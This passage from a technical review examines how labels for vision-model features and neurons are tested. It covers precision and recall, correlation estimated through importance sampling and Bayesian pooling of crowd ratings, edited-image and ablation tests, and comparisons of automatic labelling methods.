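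Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat a label as a prediction of when a unit fires, which gives these two errors standard names. Recall is the share of the images activating the feature that fit the label, here 120 of 200, or 60%. Precision is the share of the images fitting the label that activate the feature, here 120 of 1,000, or 12%. (What Zhou and colleagues called precision, the share of top images that fit the label, is a form of recall in this scheme.)

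Suppose the collection also contains 60 poodles, all of which activate the feature, and 220 images of curly fur, including all 200 that activate it. Three possible labels then compare as follows:

| Label | Top 20 images that fit | Recall | Precision | Correlation with firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 20 | 60% | 12% | 0.24 |
| Poodle | 12 | 30% | 100% | 0.54 |
| Curly fur | 20 | 100% | 91% | 0.95 |

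The top images don't show whether "dog" or "curly fur" is the better label. "Poodle" fits those images worst of the three, but it predicts the feature's behaviour much better than "dog" does.

In the usual crowdsourced test, people see a unit's top images and judge whether a description fits them. This measures only the description's recall on the strongest activations, so vague labels do well, and "animal" would pass as easily as "dog" for a unit that responds to dogs.

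Low precision can come from the feature itself rather than from an annotator's mistake. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes a known failure of SAEs called feature absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to some cases that more specialised features cover. For example, a dog feature might not activate on dalmatians because the dictionary has a separate dalmatian feature. The label "dog" would then be imperfect, but no one would write "dog, except dalmatians" from the top images.

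### Measures that penalise both errors

A good measure should give a lower score to a label that is too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested whether 18 measures do this, using units in vision and language models. They started with the best-matching concept for each unit and a record of which inputs contained it. To imitate a label that is too narrow, they deleted a random half of the concept's positive labels. To imitate one that is too broad, they added positive labels to random inputs until the concept covered twice as many. To pass, a measure's score had to fall for more than 90% of units in both checks, and also in simulations with ideal units.

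Recall never fell when the researchers added wrong labels. Precision fell for only 46% of units when they deleted correct labels. Five measures passed both tests, including correlation and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number.

Ordinary accuracy failed both checks. If a feature fires on 1% of images, a label that fits no image is right 99% of the time. This matters for SAE features because they fire rarely. In the dictionaries Colin and colleagues used, 38 of 7,680 features could be active at once, so the average feature fired on at most about 0.5% of patches. A measure similar to the one behind the two-image choice tasks also failed, because it hardly changes when a label for a rare feature is too broad.

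Even correlation is unreliable if researchers calculate it on the wrong sample. As a shortcut, language-model researchers commonly use half top examples and half random ones. With 25 of each, correlation fell for only 60% of units when the labels were too broad, compared with 99.9% under uniform sampling. The random half is often too small to include any of the inputs that a label wrongly covers. If those make up 1% of all inputs, there is a 78% chance that 25 random inputs include none of them.

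The researchers also tested the measures on units whose meaning they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where each unit stands for one class. They checked how well each measure ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and recall scored 0.67.

### Estimating the correlation from a few images

For a feature with activation a on each image and a label that is either present (c = 1) or absent (c = 0), the correlation over N images is:

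$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The result is high only if the feature tends to activate where the concept is present and not elsewhere. Running the model to get the activations costs almost nothing, but people have to supply the values of c. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (CVPR 2026), checking one label against 50,000 images would cost about $600.

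Checking a small random sample takes less effort but rarely works. Each ImageNet class appears in 50 of the 50,000 validation images. If a label names one class, a random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing no examples of it, in which case the correlation can't be estimated.

The researchers therefore used importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. The ideal chance of drawing an image is proportional to the size of its contribution to the sum above. Nobody knows that contribution before people have rated the image, so the researchers substituted an estimate of c from SigLIP, the image-text model. They drew 80% of the sample this way and 20% uniformly:

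$$q(x) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x)$$

Each sampled image is weighted by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the uniform probability, which is the same for every image. An image that was 20 times as likely to appear as under uniform sampling therefore counts one twentieth as much. The uniform part of q(x) keeps every weight at or below 5, which stops one unlikely image from dominating the estimate. It also makes it possible to detect SigLIP's mistakes, because images that SigLIP scores as irrelevant can still be sampled.

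Importance sampling reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, but the benefit depended on how well SigLIP recognised the concept. In simulations with 180 images per neuron, the average error in the correlation fell from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP detected almost perfectly, but stayed at 27% for concepts it could barely detect.

### When most of the "yes" answers are wrong

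The crowd workers who supply c also make mistakes. They saw a label and 15 images, and selected the images they thought showed the concept. To measure how often they were wrong, the researchers had nine workers rate each of 600 images for each of ten neurons, then compared the answers with ImageNet's own labels. The error rate was about 23%.

That rate makes workers' answers unreliable for rare concepts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images contain the concept and one worker rates each image. The workers will correctly say "yes" to about 8 of the 10, but they will also wrongly say "yes" to about 228 of the other 990. Even if the feature fires on exactly those 10 images, its correlation with the workers' answers will be only about 0.13.

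If workers make mistakes independently, a majority vote of three lowers the error rate to about 13%, which still leaves 133 false positives for every 9 true positives. Using nine workers per image would leave about 35 false positives and 10 true ones.

An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), estimated a single worker's error rate at 13%, based on only five neurons with clear concepts, such as lizards. The difference between the versions suggests that the error rate depends heavily on the label. Workers would probably do even worse on "vanishing point".

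Bayesian pooling uses the fact that most concepts are rare. It starts with a prior, the probability that the concept is present before anyone has looked, and updates it with each answer. If β is the prior, η is the error rate, and workers answer "yes" y times and "no" n times, the pooled probability P satisfies:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{y-n}$$

With an error rate of 23%, each "yes" multiplies the odds by about 3.3 and each "no" divides them by the same amount. The researchers used a prior of 5% for every image, or took a separate prior for each image from SigLIP. The table shows how the pooled probability changes if SigLIP's estimate for an image is, for example, 60%:

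| Answers from three workers | With a 5% prior | With a 60% prior |
|---|---|---|
| Three yes | 66% | 98% |
| Two yes, one no | 15% | 83% |
| One yes, two no | 1.5% | 31% |
| Three no | 0.1% | 4% |

With the 5% prior, two "yes" answers alone would raise the probability to only 37%. A majority vote would treat the second row of the table as a definite yes. Pooling instead uses 0.15 or 0.83 in place of c when calculating the correlation, so doubtful answers count for less.

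Pooling reduced the number of ratings needed per image to about a third. Together with importance sampling, it cut the cost of testing 1,000 labels from about $90,000 to $2,160. Each rating cost $0.004, so 180 images with three ratings each came to $2.16 per label. The earlier version used 90 images and two ratings, for a total of $720 instead of an estimated $108,000. At $2.16 each, testing all 6,600 Yonsei labels would cost about $14,300, though many describe details of a single patch that crowd workers might struggle to judge.

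### How much human judgement is left?

Using SigLIP for the prior makes the result depend partly on SigLIP's output. This matters most when SigLIP was also used in choosing the labels. For one such set of labels, written for vision transformer neurons, the average correlation was 0.25 with SigLIP's prior but only 0.10 with the 5% prior. The higher figure could be inflated because SigLIP influenced both the labels and the prior, while the workers' mistakes pull down the lower one.

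The workers also agreed poorly with one another. In the full study, Fleiss' kappa was 0.27 for labels of neurons in ResNet-50 and 0.19 for those in a vision transformer. Three of the researchers also rated images for the ten test neurons, and their kappa was 0.77, compared with 0.40 for the workers. More careful raters can therefore agree much more closely, at least on clear concepts. Some of the disagreement in the full study came from the labels themselves, since one automatic method had produced labels such as "Undetermined Selectivity".

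None of the automatic methods in the study had an average correlation much above 0.2, and the best was designed to explain a neuron's whole range of activations. A few labels did far better than average. The label for one vision transformer neuron, which seems to fire only on mountain goats and ibex, had a correlation above 0.5.

These low averages don't measure how good the Yonsei labels are, because the study tested automatic labels for neurons. Many of those neurons are polysemantic, and no single concept can explain a neuron that responds to both trains and invertebrates. Even a correct label can have a correlation below 1, because activations vary in strength while the concept is only present or absent.

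### Drawing curves at every angle

For simple patterns, researchers can avoid rater error by drawing the images themselves. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* does this for curve features, repeating a test that earlier researchers had used on InceptionV1. It measures how each feature's activation changes with the angle of a curve. Each curve feature in the second layer of the supervised ViT responded consistently to one angle, and together the features covered the full 360 degrees.

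Measuring a feature's response to synthetic curves at different angles tests its label more exactly than photographs allow. A feature labelled "upper half of a circle" should respond most to that orientation and less and less as the curve rotates. Plotting the response against the angle also shows how quickly it fades, which the top examples don't reveal. If the feature responded equally at every angle, "curve" would be a better label.

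Even a neat plot doesn't show that the feature detects only curves. A feature that responds to both upward curves and fur would produce the same plot, because the drawings contain no fur. Oikarinen and colleagues identify this as a general problem with generating test images from a label. The researcher knows that the generated images contain the concept, but has no record of which other images do. The test can therefore reveal that a label is too broad, but not that it is too narrow. To find out what else activates the feature, the researcher has to return to the photographs.

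The Yonsei researchers also had evidence from how the model builds its curve features. They traced the inputs to feature 801 of layer 3, which detects upper-half curves. Colour-contrast features in layer 0 feed a line feature in layer 1, which helps form a simpler curve feature in layer 2. Lines and curves then combine in layer 3. Other researchers had found a similar progression in InceptionV1, a very different design. This evidence makes the curve label more credible, although the same team also labelled the earlier features in the chain.

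### Position, or something that is usually there?

The position features need no drawings, because the model's records already show where each feature fires. For T patches, the mutual information that the Yonsei team used to identify them is:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p\log_2\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log_2\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

Here f_p is how often the feature fires at patch p, and f is how often it fires across all patches. If it fires equally often at every patch, I is 0. If it fires on every patch in the top row of a 14-by-14 grid and nowhere else, I is 0.37 bits.

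But a high value doesn't prove that the feature detects position. Photographs usually have the sky at the top, so a sky feature might fire on 30% of patches in the top half and 2% in the bottom half. Its mutual information with position would then be 0.12 bits, well above the team's threshold of 0.05, even though it detects sky.

Typical content is an unlikely explanation for many of the early features, which tend to fire on a single row, column or patch, because it is hard to think of an object that photographers always place in one narrow column. Some features in deeper layers could be responding to typical content. Their patterns are more diffuse, which the researchers attribute to attention mixing information between patches. Shifting the photographs would separate the two explanations, because a position feature would keep firing at the same place in the grid while a sky feature would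 move with the sky.

### Changing one thing in a photograph

Correlations across photographs can mislead when objects occur together. If umbrellas usually appear on wet streets, a feature for wet streets will correlate with "umbrella". Removing the umbrella from a photograph while leaving the street unchanged would show which one the feature responds to.

Klotz and colleagues built two collections of image pairs for this kind of test. The first starts from photographs of birds that people had annotated with attributes, such as the colour or pattern of each body part. An image generator used a reference image of the desired attribute to change only that attribute in a photograph, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one. The pairs cover 45 attributes and 33 classes of bird. The second collection pairs everyday scenes with copies from which one kind of object, such as cars, has been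 removed. The researchers checked the edits with an automatic classifier and then by hand.

They matched each annotated attribute to up to three SAE features on the original photographs, rather than writing labels for the features. They picked the feature that best fit the annotation, set aside the images it covered, and looked for another feature to cover the rest, stopping when an extra feature no longer improved the F1 score. Allowing several features makes sense because an SAE can split a concept such as "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for the belly, neither of which matches the annotation well alone.

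Next, they measured whether the matched features switched on when the generator added the attribute and off when it removed it:

$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Each Δ is the change in how often at least one matched feature fires. Suppose the features for "spotted breast" fire on 10% of the originals and 60% of the edited images, while the rate for "solid breast" falls from 70% to 40%. The score is 0.5 − (−0.3), or 0.8. The maximum is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where the edits only remove objects.

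The researchers trained SAEs of four designs on CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features. With CLIP, the score was close to zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations, as it should be. But the image-similarity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, averaged over all features, was nearly the same for trained and untrained SAEs. A high average on that score would therefore be weak evidence that a dictionary's features are interpretable, though this doesn't overturn the earlier comparison of the best features and units.

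Features could match the annotations better but respond worse to the edits. For TopK SAEs trained on the birds, the match improved up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On the scenes, the response also declined in the larger dictionaries for three of the four designs. A likely reason is that some features matched things that often accompany a concept. Luck from having more features to choose from doesn't fully explain the better match, because Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

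Across all the SAEs, a better match between features and concepts was associated with a better response to edits on the bird images. On the scene images, match and response were unrelated when several features could match a concept, and negatively related when only one could. A correlation between a feature and a concept would be expected to mislead more in scenes, because they contain many objects that occur together.

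The Yonsei team also used TopK SAEs, and at least one of its dictionaries had more than 3,000 features, which is in the range where Klotz and colleagues saw the response to edits deteriorate. The Klotz result is a reason to test the Yonsei labels with edited images, but it isn't evidence that the labels are wrong, because the two studies used different layers and training images.

Edited images also have limits. The generator may change something that neither the classifier nor the researchers detect. Klotz and colleagues also recorded only whether a feature fired, so a large drop in activation didn't count unless the activation reached zero. And passing the test doesn't show how broad a label should be. A feature for any patterned breast would respond correctly when solid feathers became spotted. Only an edit from stripes to spots would show that "spotted" was too narrow.

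### What switching a feature off adds

The checks so far concern what makes a feature fire. Ablation, which means switching the feature off, tests how its firing affects the model. Suppose a model has two features that respond to graffiti, and only one affects its score for "freight car". The label "graffiti" fits both, but switching off the first will change that score and switching off the second won't.

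The Yonsei team traced the model's answer for one photograph per class to find the graffiti feature and the misleading features they switched off for six other classes. Working backwards from the last layer, they estimated how much each feature contributed to the class score through the features already selected, and kept the top three in each layer.

The researchers compared the seven ablations with SpuFix, an existing method that analyses all of a class's training images to find and reduce misleading cues. SpuFix raised the model's score for telling the misleading cue from the real object from 0.854 to 0.917, and the ablations raised it to 0.904. Ablating features found in one photograph per class therefore achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement. This is good evidence that the selected features influence the model well beyond the photographs where the researchers found them.

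The result is also modest evidence for the labels. The test included images with the misleading cue but without the object, such as graffiti with no freight car. Switching off a feature can't change the model's answer on an image where the feature was already inactive, so at least some of the seven features must have been active on test images. But the published figures are averages over the seven classes, so they don't show which features were active.

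The team also tested the connections between features by switching off features in one layer and measuring the effect on features in later layers. In the supervised ViT, activations of the selected later features fell by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% when the researchers chose features at random. The explanations capture some real dependence between features, regardless of how people label them.

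### Matching the check to the label

The Yonsei labels range from corners inside a single patch to kinds of animal, and no one check suits them all:

| Check | Labels it can test | Labels it can't test well |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings across a whole collection | Things most people recognise in a photograph, such as dogs or graffiti | Details of one patch, and concepts that raters or the guiding model don't recognise |
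| Drawn images | Lines, curves, corners and colours | Animals, scenes and anything else that is hard to draw realistically |
| Mutual information with position | Fixed rows, columns and patches | Positions relative to an object |
| Edited photographs | Objects and attributes that a generator can change separately | Patterns that depend on the whole layout of a scene |
| Ablation | Claims about a feature's effect on the model | Claims about what makes it fire |

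The middle layers are the hardest to cover, because people rarely annotate things like vanishing points or the space between two objects, and image generators may not be able to change them in isolation. Computer-rendered scenes could help, because a researcher can move two objects apart or turn the camera while keeping everything else the same.

A researcher can test other labels with just a simple edit to an image. Feature 509 of layer 3 supposedly fires on the left side of an object. Mirroring a photograph of a car facing left moves the front of the car to the right, so the feature should now fire on the back. If it still fires on the front, the label is wrong.

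## How do automatic methods label vision features, and how good are their labels?

An automatic labeller turns a record of activations into words. The first programs picked words from a fixed list. Later ones wrote captions for the top-activating examples, and some now generate new images to test a proposed label before accepting it. Most were built to label neurons, but the same procedures work for SAE features.

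### Choosing from a list of concepts

The methods published before 2025 now serve mainly as baselines, although newer ones reuse their parts. Network Dissection (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) came first. It relies on Broden, a collection of images in which people marked the pixels belonging to each of many concepts. For each unit, the researchers kept only the regions where its activation was in its highest 0.5%, which gave a mask M(x) for every image x. They compared this mask with L_c(x), the pixels that people had marked as concept c:

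$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum_x |M(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Suppose a unit's regions cover 30,000 pixels in all, lamps cover 40,000, and 20,000 pixels are in both. The IoU for "lamp" is 20,000 / 50,000, or 0.4. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the label.

Like the F1 score, IoU falls when a label is too broad or too narrow. The weak point is the list of concepts from which labels are chosen. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods based on Broden do poorly on the late layers of ImageNet classifiers because Broden lacks concepts such as animal species. Compositional Explanations (2020) extended the list by searching for combinations such as "cat OR dog", which can also describe polysemantic neurons.

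CLIP-Dissect (2023) removed the need for marked pixels. CLIP turns images and words into vectors in a shared space, so the similarity between an image and a word can replace a person's judgement of whether the word fits. CLIP-Dissect calculates the similarity of every image to every word on a list. It then picks the word whose scores across the images best match the unit's activations on the same images.

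Linear Explanations (2024) allows a label to be a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. It fits the weights so that the sum predicts the unit's activation on all images, including those that activate it only weakly. The concept scores come from class names or from SigLIP, the image-text model used to help choose images for the crowd workers in the previous section.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes a model whose features respond to words as well as images, so researchers can name a feature after the words that activate it most. They tried 98,619 words and found a good match between words and images for most features. One feature fires on images of British currency, buildings and food, but its top words are mostly names of cities. A person still had to come up with "British" as a sensible label for both the images and the words.

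### Writing captions for the top examples

MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues trained on the human descriptions in MILANNOTATIONS, was the first widely used labeller to write free text. Given the highlighted regions E of a unit's top images, it searches for the description d with the highest pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(d;E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

The first term is high if the description is likely for these regions. The second is high if the description is likely for any unit, so subtracting it penalises generic descriptions.

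Describe-and-Dissect (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) labels a unit using existing models and needs no training of its own. A captioning model describes crops from the images that most activate the unit, and a language model condenses the captions into candidate labels. An image generator then makes images of each candidate so that the researchers can see which ones activate the unit.

Captions of top images tend to name whatever is most prominent in them. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, give the example of a neuron that responds to cartons. Cats often sit in cartons, so a captioning model may label the neuron "cat". To avoid this, they pair each top image with the most similar image on which the neuron's activation is below average. For a cat in a carton, that might be a cat on a sofa. A vision-language model then receives both sets of images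 and describes what appears only in the top images.

The same pairs can improve matching against a word list. If φ(x) is an image's CLIP vector, scaled to length 1, the adjusted vector for a top image is:

$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\langle \phi(x^+),\phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-)$$

Setting γ to 0 leaves the first image's vector unchanged, while setting it to 1 removes the part that points in the direction of the second image's vector, so most of the cat disappears and the carton remains. This may also remove part of the carton if the two concepts overlap in CLIP's space, so the researchers made γ adjustable. They found that contrasting images made labels more specific and more accurate. They assessed the labels with generated images and SigLIP scores, not human raters.

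In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) labelled features without using their top-activating images. They trained SAEs on the vision encoders of two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. They then gave the model a blank white image, added one feature's direction to the vector at every position, and asked the model to describe the image. For one feature, the label written from top-activating images was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". The description produced by steering was of thin, intertwining branches with dark berries, and did not mention a bird.

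To compare the methods, they generated images from each label and measured how often these activated the feature more than a random photograph did. For a middle layer of Gemma 3, steering alone scored 0.68, top images with heatmaps scored 0.79, and the two together scored 0.84. Steering also improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters. But the method requires a vision model with a language model attached, so it wouldn't work directly on the supervised ViT or DINOv2 that the Yonsei team labelled. Its labels also describe what the feature makes the language model write, which may differ from what activates the feature.

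How the images are displayed affects the labels models write, as it did for people. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which steering and top images differed most in one of their scores. When the top images had heatmaps, 125 labels named an animal where the label from steering named the background. When black masks hid the inactive patches, about 20 did. These features are extreme cases, so the rates would be lower in a random sample. But labels written from heatmaps scored higher overall for Gemma 3. In early results from *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), adding heatmaps to plain images and text typically raised a label's F1 score by about 0.2.

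Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) argue in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* that masks can also hide the context needed to recognise an object. They gave their labeller, LLaVA-72B, five masked images per feature, along with each image's question and answer from the dataset. CLIP ranked a feature's label first for that feature's images 45% of the time, compared with 15% for an earlier method that used only the masked images.

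The gain is smaller than it looks. For the same 5,000 features, the new method produced about 600 visual labels and the old one produced 1,391, so the number of labels that ranked first rose only from roughly 210 to 270. Ranking first is also easier with fewer competing labels. The test also used the same five images that the labels came from.

### Testing a guess before accepting it

MAIA (2024) was the first well-known agent for labelling vision features. It uses a vision-language model that can retrieve the images that most activate a unit, generate new images and edit existing ones, then revise its description based on the results. For example, it could remove the cat from a picture of a cat in a carton and check whether the unit still fires.

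Labelling features with MAIA is expensive. Using GPT-4o, Oikarinen and colleagues paid $65 to label 100 neurons in ResNet-50 and $116 to label 100 in a vision transformer. These costs include second attempts at about 30 neurons that got no description the first time. At those prices, labelling 6,600 features would cost between $4,300 and $7,700. The smaller open models they tried could not run MAIA because they failed to write working code or lost track of the images.

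*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) labels a neuron with a simple loop. It starts with ten ImageNet classes, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, is given the class names and their scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator draws five pictures of the concept, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one broader concept that summarises the best three. The concept with the highest score becomes the label.

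For one neuron, the starting list included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop produced "weightlifting", which activated the neuron more. The summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower. On average, the highest-scoring label came from the language model for 25% of neurons and from the ImageNet list for the rest. The loop can fail when nothing on the starting list is close to the right label, as happened with a neuron for graduation attire.

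Choosing the label with the highest average favours narrow labels. If a neuron responds to all red fruit but most strongly to strawberries, pictures of strawberries will have a higher average than pictures of mixed red fruit, so the loop will choose "strawberry" even though it misses most of what activates the neuron. The loop checks whether a label's images activate the neuron, but it doesn't look for other images that do.

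Zaigrajew and colleagues also edited photographs to remove the labelled object. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding neuron's activation almost to zero. In other cases the edit left the object in place or introduced errors, which made it hard to know whether the label was wrong.

### Five methods on 200 neurons

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues compared five of these methods on 100 random neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of a vision transformer. They scored each label by the crowdsourced correlation explained in the previous section, once with the same prior for every image and once with SigLIP's estimates as the prior.

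| Method | ResNet-50, same prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Transformer, same prior | Transformer, SigLIP prior | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (one concept) | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 | 0.125 |
| INVERT (one concept) | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 | 0.122 |
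| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 | 0.120 |

INVERT (2023) chooses labels from the names of a dataset's classes and groups of classes. It did about as well as the two methods that write labels with language models. Both methods based on image-text similarity did better than these three.

Oikarinen and colleagues say Linear Explanations succeeded because it is the only one of the five methods that fits a neuron's whole range of activations. The language-model methods use only strong activations, which can make their labels too specific. Their labels also varied more in quality, describing some neurons very accurately and others poorly.

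Linear Explanations had another advantage because it chose its labels with SigLIP, which also supplied one of the priors. With the same prior for every image, the method's average score falls to 0.165. It still leads, but on ResNet-50 its margin over Describe-and-Dissect is only 0.02, and each score has a standard error of more than 0.01.

The low scores of the language-model methods are weak evidence of what current models could do. MAIA ran on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and Describe-and-Dissect on Llama 3.1 8B, also from 2024. The methods were tested on neurons, and Oikarinen and colleagues expect language-model methods to do better on SAE features, whose top images are more representative of everything the features respond to. Crowd workers may also have favoured simple labels over ones that require specialist knowledge.

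Zaigrajew and colleagues provide a newer comparison that uses image models to evaluate the labels. They generated images from each label and measured how well the neuron's activation separated those images from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LINE scored 0.95, CLIP-Dissect 0.84, INVERT 0.82 and Describe-and-Dissect 0.76. The Describe-and-Dissect average is too low because a bug in the original code affected its results on the vision transformers.

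Part of LINE's lead on this test came from using the same image generator in its loop as the test used. When the researchers gave LINE a different generator, its score fell but stayed above those of the other methods. They also correlated each neuron's activations with SigLIP's scores for its label on existing rather than generated images. LINE came first again, but its average correlation was only 0.047, against 0.041 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.024 for the other two methods. Images generated from a label can therefore activate a neuron strongly even when the label predicts very little about when the neuron fires.

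The correlations depend heavily on how researchers calculate them, so scores from different papers are not comparable. For CLIP-Dissect labels in the same layer of ResNet-50, Zaigrajew and colleagues obtained an average correlation of 0.033 with SigLIP as the judge, while Oikarinen and colleagues had obtained 0.190. Zaigrajew and colleagues also found that Describe-and-Dissect scored higher than CLIP-Dissect, reversing the order in the older study.

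### Predicting activations from the label

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a different test for language models. One model reads passages of text with a neuron's activation on each token and writes an explanation of the neuron. A second model receives only the explanation and some passages, and predicts the activation on each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A high score means that the explanation contains enough information to predict the neuron's activations well, at least on the passages tested.

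*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* adapted this procedure to vision in 2026. The researchers divided each image into a 4-by-4 grid and had LLaVA 1.5 caption the textures, shapes and colours in each square. For each feature, they took the ten images with the highest average activation. They gave a Gemma model the captions and activations, rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 10, for five of these images and had it name the common concept. They then gave it that concept with captions from the other five images and five random ones, and had it predict the activation on all 160 squares.

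In one of their examples, feature 4762 had an activation of 5 on a grassy field, 6 on a leaf and 6 on a blue sky with white clouds. The model labelled the feature as responding to green vegetation. This label doesn't explain the activation on the sky, yet its simulation score was 0.76.

The score can be high because half the test images are top examples and half are random. In the researchers' published predictions for this feature, squares from the start of the list had real activations of 4 or 5, and those from the end had 1 or 2. Predicting high values for the first group and zero for the second is enough for a strong correlation, so the label only has to separate images where the feature is very active from images where it is barely active, much as in the two-image choice tasks.

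The captions are informative. When the researchers shuffled them among the squares, the average score for one SAE dropped from 0.35 to −0.01. Beyond a certain size, a larger language model made little difference. Gemma 4 scored 0.33 with both 4 billion and 26 billion parameters, so the captions may be what limits the score.

Average scores for 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, with TopK SAEs scoring lowest. The Yonsei labels also describe features from TopK SAEs, but these scores are poor evidence about ordinary TopK SAEs. The ones in this experiment kept 20% of their 12,288 features active at once, compared with 0.5% in the dictionaries that Colin and colleagues used, and a feature that fires on a fifth of all patches is unlikely to have a simple meaning.

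### Does the simulation score agree with people?

The same researchers tested their score against people in their experiment on branches and water. The 16 participants who gave usable answers described the features and then predicted activations on ten new images for each feature. The main analysis excludes six of the 20 images because the feature was inactive everywhere in them, so a correlation could be calculated only for the other 14.

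Across those 14 images, the accuracy of Gemma's predictions correlated with the accuracy of people's at 0.62. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the relationship could be almost absent or very close. Testing only two features is a bigger limitation. Researchers use simulation scores to decide which features are interpretable, and two features are too few to establish whether the score would rank a hundred features as people would.

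Gemma scored higher than the average participant, with 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. Participants' scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.31, so several probably matched or beat the model. Most people had found the right concept in both cases and lost accuracy when they had to predict 160 numbers. Gemma's advantage may therefore come more from making those predictions consistently than from identifying the concept better.

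The model correctly predicted zero for four of the six images where the feature was inactive. Seven of the 16 participants did better, and the researchers noticed that they had written more detailed descriptions than the others. Specific labels helped people recognise when a feature was absent, which cannot be tested with top examples alone.

### Why different scores disagree

Some measures of interpretability need no label at all. The best known is the monosemanticity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, which measures how much the images that activate a feature resemble one another. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* calculates it for n images as:

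$$\text{MS} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{l\neq i} a_i\,a_l\,S_{il}$$

Here a_i is the feature's activation on image i, scaled from 0 to 1, and S_il is the similarity between images i and l, computed with a separate vision model. A pair of images counts only if both activate the feature.

The researchers compared the monosemanticity score, the simulation score and five other measures, such as how accurately the SAE reconstructs its input and how similar its two most similar directions are. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation above 0.6 or below -0.6, and none of those pairs included the monosemanticity score or the simulation score. These two scores did not correlate with each other. The researchers conclude that no single measure can establish that a vision SAE is interpretable.

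The conclusion is probably right, but part of the disagreement comes from the formula. It divides by the total number of pairs, most of which contribute nothing if the feature rarely fires. If a feature fires at full strength on 100 of 10,000 images and those 100 are identical, it scores 0.0001. A feature that fires at full strength on 5,000 images with an average similarity of only 0.2 scores 0.05, which is 500 times as high.

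The published results follow this pattern. For every vision model and dataset, the score was highest for the SAE with about 50% of its features active, lower for the one with 20%, and lowest for the one with 0.8%. Dividing by the total weight of the pairs would remove the effect. The original study reported scores of up to 0.86 for the best features. A rarely active feature could not score that high with this formula, so the original study probably calculated the score differently.

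Another measure, the share of feature pairs that ever fire on the same image, was exactly 1 for 23 of the 27 combinations, so it varied too little to correlate strongly with any other measure. These results are still a good reason to distrust any single score, but they don't show that every score measures something different.

### Can a model replace the human rater?

Models have come closer to matching people at rating existing labels, which is a narrower task, than at writing them. Liu and colleagues compared their automatic score for descriptions of language-model features with two researchers' ratings of the same descriptions. Across 40 features, the score agreed with one researcher on whether the description passed in 38 cases, and with the other in 37.

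The most detailed comparison with images comes from Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, a study of features inside image generators. The researchers strengthened or suppressed chosen features and asked annotators what had changed in the picture. Annotators saw the original and the altered image, without knowing which features the researchers had changed, and picked from a fixed set of answers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open vision-language model from 2026, then answered the same questions. Five of the ten experiments had three annotators each:

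| What the rater had to judge | Model's agreement with an annotator | Annotators' agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a cat has disappeared | 93% | 90% |
| Whether a cat or dog has appeared or disappeared | 87% | 85% |
| Whether "bat" became an animal or sports equipment | 83% | 87% |
| Where an object is in the picture | 72% | 74% |
| Whether an altered bat is still recognisable as one | 49% | 79% |

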